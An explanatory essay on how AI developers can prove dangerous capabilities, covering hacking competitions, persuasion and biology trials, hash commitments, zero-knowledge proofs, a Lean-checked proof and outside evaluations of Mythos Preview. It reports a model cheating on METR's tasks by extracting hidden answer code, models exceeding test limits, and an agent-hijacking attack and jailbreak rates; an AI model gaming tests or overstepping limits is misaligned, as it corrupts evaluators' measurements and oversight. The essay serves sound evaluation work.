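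DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws, or 77 per cent, and repaired 43. On its results page, DARPA instead says they found 86 per cent, up from 37 per cent at the semifinal. Even a well-run event can produce two versions of its main result, which is a good reason to define in advance what will count.

The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* says that the organisers were reporting these to the software's maintainers. A developer that uses real code in a demonstration should expect unplanted flaws to turn up and should decide how to report them before the first attempt. Otherwise, observers may leave knowing about a flaw that has not been fixed.

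DARPA wanted defenders to use the winning systems, so finalists had to agree to release them in order to collect their prizes. A developer with a dangerous model could copy the competition's rules without that condition.

### What each field allows

Dangerous capabilities are easiest to demonstrate safely in cybersecurity, because a test network can run exact copies of real software and an attack on it harms nobody if the network stays isolated. The least realistic part of the simulation is the human defenders, who in a real company might notice the attack and respond.

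#### Persuasion

A convincing test of an AI's ability to persuade needs people who agree to take part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with plans filed before data collection, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

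The comparison is convincing because the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the non-political chat, and AI raised it by a further 4.6. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

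Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which suggests that it won by supplying more information. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. But in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

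Charity and ordinary policy questions are harmless stand-ins for fraud and political manipulation, so they do not show whether the same models could defraud someone of their savings. Participants who signed up for paid surveys may also differ from people who would avoid such a conversation. The researchers published their data and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts, both for privacy and because transcripts labeled with how much each conversation changed someone's mind could help train more persuasive models.

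#### Biology

Dangerous capabilities are hardest to demonstrate in biology, because an audience can't judge the evidence without seeing a working protocol. CivAI, a nonprofit that shows officials the risks of AI, built an app that got two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce what looked like step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. CivAI did not release the app. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reports that the group gave about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials.

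CivAI's demonstration was good evidence that safeguards could fail. One group of senior congressional staff was shocked because lobbyists for a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such answers. The demonstration was much weaker evidence that the instructions would work. TIME's reporter could not judge them, and Google said it could not verify research it had not been able to review. Anthropic's own trials had placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet below its threshold for danger. CivAI says independent biologists and virologists found the steps "by and large correct", but a novice might still fail to carry them out.

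Observers can also try the tools themselves. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* describes an exhibition where Representative Bill Foster and congressional staff used AI tools, including one that designed viruses. Observers who use a tool themselves have less reason to suspect that the presenter picked a lucky example, but most politicians could not tell a working virus design from a useless one.

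A laboratory trial can test whether novices benefit from a model's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had access only to the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no technical guidance from staff.

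Their tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. Together, these tasks model reverse genetics, or building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. This type of virus is not known to cause disease, so they could test relevant skills without anyone making a dangerous pathogen.

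The researchers guarded against bias. They registered the main outcome before the trial. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, so that others could audit the assignment. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before staff assessed them, so the assessors did not know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the amount of virus needed for success after the trial had ended, but before they learned which group each participant was in.

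Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without it, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance) and got further through the steps of most tasks. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

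Tests on a computer can give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent on written and coding tasks in biology. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a developer could make its model look more or less dangerous by choosing one kind of test over the other. Many of the written tests also no longer distinguish between leading models. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a researcher at SecureBio says that models have "pretty much saturated" many of them.

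Laboratory trials are also slow. While Hong and colleagues' trial was running, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the trial's results came out six months after it ended. An eight-week trial uses up half of a four-month lead over open models before anyone has analysed the data. A developer that needs a quick answer will have to rely on computer tests and expert judgement, and correct them later with a laboratory trial.

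### Theatre, advertising and races

A demonstration is more credible if somebody outside the company sets the task and the company has to report its failures, because it can then be embarrassed in public. When the company chooses what to show, as in many product launches, it may win customers by making its model look powerful. A success still benefits the company commercially under the stricter rules, so the observers should not depend on it for money or future access.

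Demonstrations also reveal that a capability exists, and someone who learns that a model can break into a certain kind of system knows what to look for in other models. This matters little if the developer has already announced the capability, or if available models come close to it. When outsiders do not suspect the capability, the developer can show it only to the people who need to act. But everyone else must then trust those people, and news may spread anyway. CivAI kept its app private, but TIME's readers learned which older models it had used.

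#### The Franck Report

The worry that a demonstration could start a race predates AI. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. The scientists doubted that secrecy could protect the United States for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics.

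The proposal failed within ten days. A panel of the project's leading scientists concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender, and on 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, sided with the panel, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, also wrote in 1947 that nothing would have harmed the effort to obtain a surrender more than a demonstration followed by a dud, and that there were no bombs to waste. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), the panel did advise telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before using the weapon.

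The two groups disagreed partly because they wanted different things from a demonstration. Franck and colleagues mainly wanted to make a postwar agreement possible, while the panel asked whether a demonstration would end the war. An AI developer faces a similar choice of audience, because a test that convinces a security engineer may mean nothing to a minister.

A failed demonstration would be less of a setback for an AI developer, which can run the model again. The greater danger is that observers conclude the model is safe. A failure proves little about what a model cannot do, so observers should agree beforehand not to treat one as evidence of safety.

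Franck and colleagues also warned that their proposal could start an arms race, which without an agreement would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". If an agreement looked unlikely, they preferred to reveal nothing for as long as possible, so that other countries would join the race reluctantly and without knowing that the bomb worked. AI developers would gain less from secrecy because they already compete openly, but a convincing demonstration could still draw money and talent into developing the dangerous capability it showed. That risk is easier to justify when the demonstration could help secure an agreement, such as the shared capability limits that OpenAI has proposed.

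#### Agreeing beforehand what would count

People who fear catastrophe from AI have proposed getting the audience to agree in advance what result would change their minds. The developer or a third party would describe the planned demonstration to officials and ask what they would do if it succeeded. Ideally the officials would commit to a specific action, such as requiring outside tests or funding urgent repairs. This makes it harder for them to dismiss the result afterwards, and for the developer to claim that a minor success proves something important.

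Asking observers beforehand what would change their minds can also show that a demonstration is not worth the risk. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, people who disagreed about the danger of AI considered what evidence would move them. The most influential evidence would have been a finding by outside evaluators that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but this would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A sceptic might reasonably see no need for drastic action at either level. For such an audience, the developer could choose a narrower decision that a successful attack would be enough to change, such as whether a bank should repair its software this week.

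## Publishing results while withholding the model

A demonstration mainly convinces the people who attend it, because everyone else has to take their word for it. A developer can reach a wider audience by publishing something anyone can check without using the model. This could be a digital fingerprint of a document it will reveal later, a cryptographic proof about something that stays secret, or a result that is much easier to check than to find, such as a mathematical proof.

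### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. A developer can therefore publish the digest of a secret document now and the document itself months later. Readers can then compute the document's digest and check whether it matches the earlier one.

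Such a commitment should be hiding, meaning that the digest reveals nothing about the document, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later produce a different document with the same digest. Anthropic uses a hash function called SHA-3-512, which produces 512-bit digests. Finding two documents with the same digest by trial and error would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make. The digest hides the document only if the document is hard to guess. If the document contained only "yes" or "no", a reader could hash both words and see which digest matched. A developer with a short message should therefore add a long random number before hashing it, but a detailed technical report is already too hard to guess.

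Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hash commitments for flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. It works as follows.

1. Anthropic describes each flaw in JSON, a text format for data. The record includes the project, the exact version of the code, the flaw's location, a technical description, steps to reproduce it and ratings of its severity. It also includes a digest of the proof of concept, a file that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can't swap that file later either.
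2. It puts the record into a canonical form, with the field names in order, no spaces between elements and a fixed text encoding. Otherwise two people could write the same information in slightly different ways and get different digests.
3. It computes the SHA-3-512 digest and lists it. Until Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, the ledger shows only the digest and a date.
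4. After sending the report, Anthropic adds its status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
5. When the maintainers' time to fix the flaw has run out, Anthropic names the project and publishes the record.
6. Anyone can download the record, compute its digest and compare it with the ledger.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and most of the flaws had no known fix. A matching digest proves that nobody has changed the record since Anthropic computed the digest, so the company cannot, for example, raise a severity rating afterwards or add something it learned from the maintainers.

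A digest does not prove that the flaw is real, because a false report can also be hashed. Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce many of the findings. But of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to maintainers, it sent 3,225 without that check, and it warns that some of these may be false alarms. The digest also cannot show that Claude found the flaw unaided, because a human researcher's report could be hashed in the same way.

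The ledger is weak evidence of when Anthropic found something. The commitment date comes from the company's own records, and it can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the digest or first listed it. Outsiders can get a more reliable date by saving copies of the ledger, since a copy from 2 November proves that its digests existed by then. A developer that wants credit for an early discovery should send the digest to an independent organisation when it makes the discovery.

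A dishonest developer could also commit to hundreds of claims and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. Anthropic limits this by never removing a digest, even when it withdraws a finding. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the digest and date, so they can count the abandoned findings but cannot learn what was wrong with them. They also cannot spot duplicates, because two records of the same flaw have unrelated digests. In its November update, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

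### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can't use a hash commitment to persuade anyone until it reveals the document, which may be too late for an official who has to act this week. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can immediately convince people that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Ann wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Bob holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, Bob can be confident that the balls differ, but he does not know which ball is which colour.

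*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that a proof about a computation usually shows that somebody ran a particular program on a particular input and got a particular output. Software translates the program into a long series of additions and multiplications and produces a short proof that all of them were correct. The input can stay secret, and checking the proof can take milliseconds even if the original computation took hours. A proof system is sound if nobody can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

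#### Proving that a flaw exists

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that takes a program's public code and a secret input that triggers a flaw. It simulates a simple computer running the program and checks for a chosen kind of error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for an image. The resulting proof shows that the error occurs, but not which input causes it or where in the code it happens. A developer could use such a proof to show that its model has found a serious flaw before anyone has fixed it.

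The researchers tested the tool on three flaws that were already public and had fixes.

| Program | Flaw | Simulated steps | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | Memory error | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | Memory error | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | Heartbleed, which exposes other users' data | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

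A day and a half is acceptable for a flaw as serious as Heartbleed. But the two sides have to exchange messages throughout, so each sceptic needs a separate session. The sceptic also has to check that the statement being proved means what it appears to mean. For Heartbleed, the researchers labelled the private data in OpenSSL's code, and a badly placed label could make harmless behaviour look like a leak. The proof also reveals a little information, including the kind of flaw and the maximum number of steps needed to trigger it, which might help an attacker narrow the search.

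Cheesecloth starts from a program's source code, which many companies keep secret. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it is practical to prove real exploits without the source code and for a wide range of flaws. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a similar proof for blockchains, which shows that a secret series of transactions would, for example, drain an account, while revealing only the blockchain's state before and after. Because the proof follows the same rules as the live system, the attack would work there too.

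#### Google's proof about a quantum attack

In March 2026, researchers at Google and several other institutions used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a new attack. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were nearly 20 times higher. No existing machine can run the attack, but the researchers wanted people to start replacing the cryptography. They kept secret the attack's quantum circuits, which are its detailed instructions. But they worried that an estimate without evidence could harm cryptocurrencies by undermining public confidence, so they published the zero-knowledge proof, which they generated with a program.

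1. It computed a digest of the secret circuit and made the digest public.
2. It used the circuit as the starting point for generating 9,024 random test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the answers.
4. It counted the qubits and operations and confirmed that they were below the published limits.

Google had to settle on a circuit before anyone knew the test inputs, because otherwise it could have built one that worked only on those inputs. In this case, any change to the circuit also changes the test inputs.

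The number of tests protects against repeated attempts. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability below

0.99<sup>9024</sup> < 2<sup>−130</sup>

The 9,024 tests guard against a cheat who keeps making small changes to such a faulty circuit in private until one version passes. Five hundred tests would catch such a circuit more than 99 per cent of the time, but the cheat would expect one to pass after about 150 tries. With 9,024 tests, no computer could make enough tries.

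The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on a curve, and readers have to work out the rest. The full attack repeats this step 28 times. Each repetition takes up to 2.7 million computationally demanding operations, plus about 0.2 million to look up stored values, so the total is up to about 81 million, within the announced limit of 90 million. The 500,000-qubit figure also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

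Two weeks later, Google's original software accepted a forged proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the security company exploited bugs in the program that counted a circuit's operations to "prove" that it had a circuit needing none of the most resource-intensive ones. The cryptography worked correctly. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its own estimates. Trail of Bits wrote that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. The company found the bugs only because Google had published its simulator and instructions, which is a good reason for any developer to publish its checking code.

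The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, designed circuits that need similar resources after combining ideas from Google's earlier papers. Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper, first wanted to publish Google's circuits, and the proof was a compromise with people who thought this unwise. He now favours open publication. He thinks that announcing a secret solution draws many more people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find, and that criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

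Gidney's objection is persuasive for cryptography, which takes years to replace. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives Google's own deadline for moving to safer methods as 2029, so two months of secrecy made little difference. The objection is less persuasive for an ordinary software flaw, which the maintainers might fix within weeks. Even then, defenders eventually need the technical details, so a proof can only postpone disclosure.

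#### Proving a hidden model's score

The same method can in principle verify a test score without revealing the model. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer publishes a digest of the model's weights, runs the model on a set of questions, and proves that a model with that digest produced each answer. An extra proof can confirm the total score while keeping the individual answers secret, so competitors cannot train their own models on them. Customers can later ask for proof that the same model is answering their requests, which would expose a developer that tests one model and sells another.

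As with Google's circuit, the developer must commit to the weights before it sees the questions. South and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to pass a test would also pass every cryptographic check. It is safer if the developer publishes the digest first and an outside examiner chooses the questions afterwards. If the questions are too sensitive to publish, as they may be in biology, the examiner can publish a digest of them instead. The audience then has to trust the examiner that the test is good.

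In 2024 producing these proofs was far too slow for a leading model. South and colleagues' largest language model had only 250,000 weights, yet proving a single token, a word or part of a word, took about 46 minutes and needed a 219 GB file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of weights, one token from a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 140 years. Specialised code for graphics processors can be faster, and the researchers cite proofs for some larger language models. But a hacking test may need many thousands of tokens, and the proof would also have to cover the software that the model attacks. Letting an outsider run the test is probably much easier.

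A proved score also applies only to the prompts and tools the developer used, so a low score on a hacking test does not prove that the model is safe.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that proves a secret program obeys a public rule in everything it could do. The method requires an exact description of how the program moves from one state to the next, so it is more promising for the control software around a model, such as a program that cuts off a user's access, than for the model itself.

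### Results that are cheap to check

Some results need no special cryptography because anyone can check them directly. A mathematical proof, for example, is usually safe to publish in full, unlike a working exploit. Proving a hard theorem is strong evidence that a model can solve difficult problems, although it does not show that the model can break into networks.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step quickly. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians have to check those by reading the manuscripts themselves.

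#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional proof.

Experts confirmed the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization, which promotes the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematics library, certified it on 21 November. They could do this even though nobody fully understood the argument, but they had to do more than check that Lean accepted the code.

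First, they had to make sure that the code proved the right theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that it cannot confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. A small mistake in translating the problem into Lean could leave a valid proof of something much easier. The Mathlib library already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this version, so he could not have adjusted the statement to suit his proof.

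The proof might also have relied on a hidden assumption. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a Lean file can add its own axioms, which are statements assumed without proof, or use the word "sorry" to skip a step. Sutherland, one of the people who checked the release, compiled all 175,187 files and found only Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report.

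Finally, the checking software could have had a bug, as Google's did. The organisations guarded against this by using several independent checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The experts ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the check. In Sutherland's tests, con-leche took just over three minutes and another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes.

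In December the certificate still covered only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, and Sutherland's checks included statements related to it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

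### Checking how the model did it

A correct answer can still come with a false claim about the model. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he did not know about, and the executive withdrew the claim. Checking the solutions with the proof checker Lean would not have exposed the mistake, because they could be correct. The same month, according to Lean FRO, an AI-written Lean proof resolved another of Erdős's problems, number 707. Anyone could use the proof to confirm the answer, but not to tell whether somebody had found it before.

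The evidence for Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker than the evidence for the theorem itself. It comes mainly from Alpöge, who says that he steered the research and built on a 1969 proof of a similar result, while Claude supplied crucial steps and "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics, which makes it more believable that those parts came from Claude. But he works for Anthropic, which listed on the stock market that week, and nobody outside the company appears to have watched the work. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement did not say which version of Claude he used. Later coverage described it as an internal version.

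Even simple facts about the project became confused. The Hindustan Times reported that a machine-written draft of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure. Experts had confirmed 17 million lines of code within a day, but they had no similar way to check the remark about the draft.

These details can matter more than the result in deciding whether to release a model. If Claude needed an expert to guide it, a novice with the same model might achieve nothing. Computing costs and failed attempts also matter, as they do in a demonstration. Readers can learn little about the reliability of OpenAI's model from its 722 manuscripts unless they know how many problems it attempted.

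Anthropic gives more information about failures in its work on software flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2 per cent. They had reviewed only about one in six of Claude's 37,966 findings, and Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones, so the rate may differ for the rest. The rate also does not measure how many flaws Claude missed.

A developer can apply the rules of a supervised demonstration here. It would publish a digest of its problems, prompts and computing budget before it starts, then reveal them later with every result. Readers could then tell if it had left out any failures, but they couldn't rule out that people had helped the model, because the developer could edit its logs before handing them over. To check that the model worked alone, someone outside the company has to watch it work or run it themselves.

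## Letting outside evaluators test the model

Outside evaluators who run a model can choose the tasks, repeat them and count the failures. But the developer has to let them use a capability it considers too dangerous to release. Before testing starts, the two sides have to agree on who will run the tests, what the testers may access, how long they have, who sets the tasks and who may publish the results.

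### The terms of a test

Developers mostly turn to government institutes, nonprofits and security companies, whose specialists can find problems the developer has missed. In July 2025, for example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws, but the product's other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

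Testers can find more if they have deeper access, but deeper access also puts more at risk.

| Access | What the tester can learn | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with safeguards on | What an ordinary customer could get from the model | Little more than any customer account does |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | The dangerous capability, if someone steals a tester's login |
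| Fine-tuning | Whether further training removes refusals or brings out hidden abilities | A more dangerous version of the model |
| Internals | Signs inside the model that it recognises a test or is holding back | The weights, if the tester receives a copy |
| Employee-level access | How the company trained the model, what went wrong and whether staff follow the safety rules | Trade secrets and details of the safeguards |

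Structured access reduces most of these risks.

Testers often have only days to examine a model that attackers can spend months on. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before the model's release in September 2026. It ran five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary.

Testers usually bring their own tasks, so that the developer cannot pick ones that suit the model or train it on them. But the developer often knows best how to get good results from the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to measure a system that can run programs and work for hours. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the testers a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool.

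Testers also need to see how the model reached its answers. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A tester who saw only the final scores might have unknowingly counted the cheating as success and reported the highest figure.

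### Testing with and without safeguards

Evaluators can test a model without its safeguards to estimate what someone could do with it after stealing it or defeating those safeguards, or test it with the safeguards in place to estimate how well they work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that either result can mislead on its own and works through the four possible combinations of the two.

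If testers find no dangerous capability and the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, it is probably safe to release, even as open weights. If they find no dangerous capability but the model complies with dangerous requests, the developer may still be able to release it, but needs better safeguards before building a more capable model. A dangerous model that reliably refuses such requests may be suitable for release through a controlled interface, but not for download. A dangerous model that often complies should stay with the developer until its safeguards improve.

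Evaluators can easily mistake a model's refusal for inability, as in the biology test that Astra partly refused. Bowen and colleagues give a more serious example. Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 models covered dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place, but customers of its cloud service could fine-tune the models with no restriction on the training data. A customer could use that service to remove the refusals, and Google's results gave little indication of what the model would do then.

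Multiplying the two results also understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can try jailbreaks until one works and then reuse it. Suppose a model without safeguards completes an attack on half its attempts, and one jailbreak in twenty works. Multiplying gives a success rate of 2.5 per cent, but an attacker who has found a working jailbreak will succeed on half of attempts until the developer notices. The test without safeguards is therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, while the test with safeguards is the better guide to how many casual users the developer will stop.

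In early 2025, according to Bowen and colleagues, outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they could not get any other version. That has since changed in some cases. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning. In an August explanation of two incidents in which models had gone beyond the limits of outside tests, OpenAI (2026) cautioned that tests with lowered safeguards measure underlying ability, not how its public products behave.

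### Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, outsiders could check only a small part of its case for doing so. The technical evidence came mainly from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's own security researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code and run experiments. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

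Carlini and colleagues claim that Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines over a network. When the researchers gave the model a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it produced a working exploit 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts.

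More than 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so it could not responsibly describe them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published hash commitments for some of the flaws and exploits.

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation from 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases, and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. These results support the larger figure only if the 198 reports were typical, and they may not have been, because Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws it considered most severe.

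### AISI's simulated attack

AISI used its own tasks to test Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

Each of those tasks tests only one skill, so AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To take it over, a model has to complete 32 steps across many machines, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary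 office systems before reaching the equipment.

AISI's tests gave the public its first detailed results from outside Anthropic, but ten attempts are too few to measure reliability. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). At 7 per cent, an attacker would need about ten attempts for an even chance of at least one success, while at 65 per cent the first attempt would probably succeed.

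The small number of attempts also makes it harder to compare models. Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of its ten attempts, but a model with a success rate as high as 31 per cent could plausibly fail ten times in a row. The completions alone therefore don't prove that Mythos Preview is better. The average number of steps is more informative because it also includes the attempts that fell short.

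In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That improvement could easily be luck, because two models that both succeed 45 per cent of the time would differ by three or more completions in ten about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed the industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes the improvement more convincing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's original result within weeks.

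The simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. No defenders watched them, they lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start, whereas a real attacker has to get in first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

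The test may understate the danger because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. The model was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget could expect better results.

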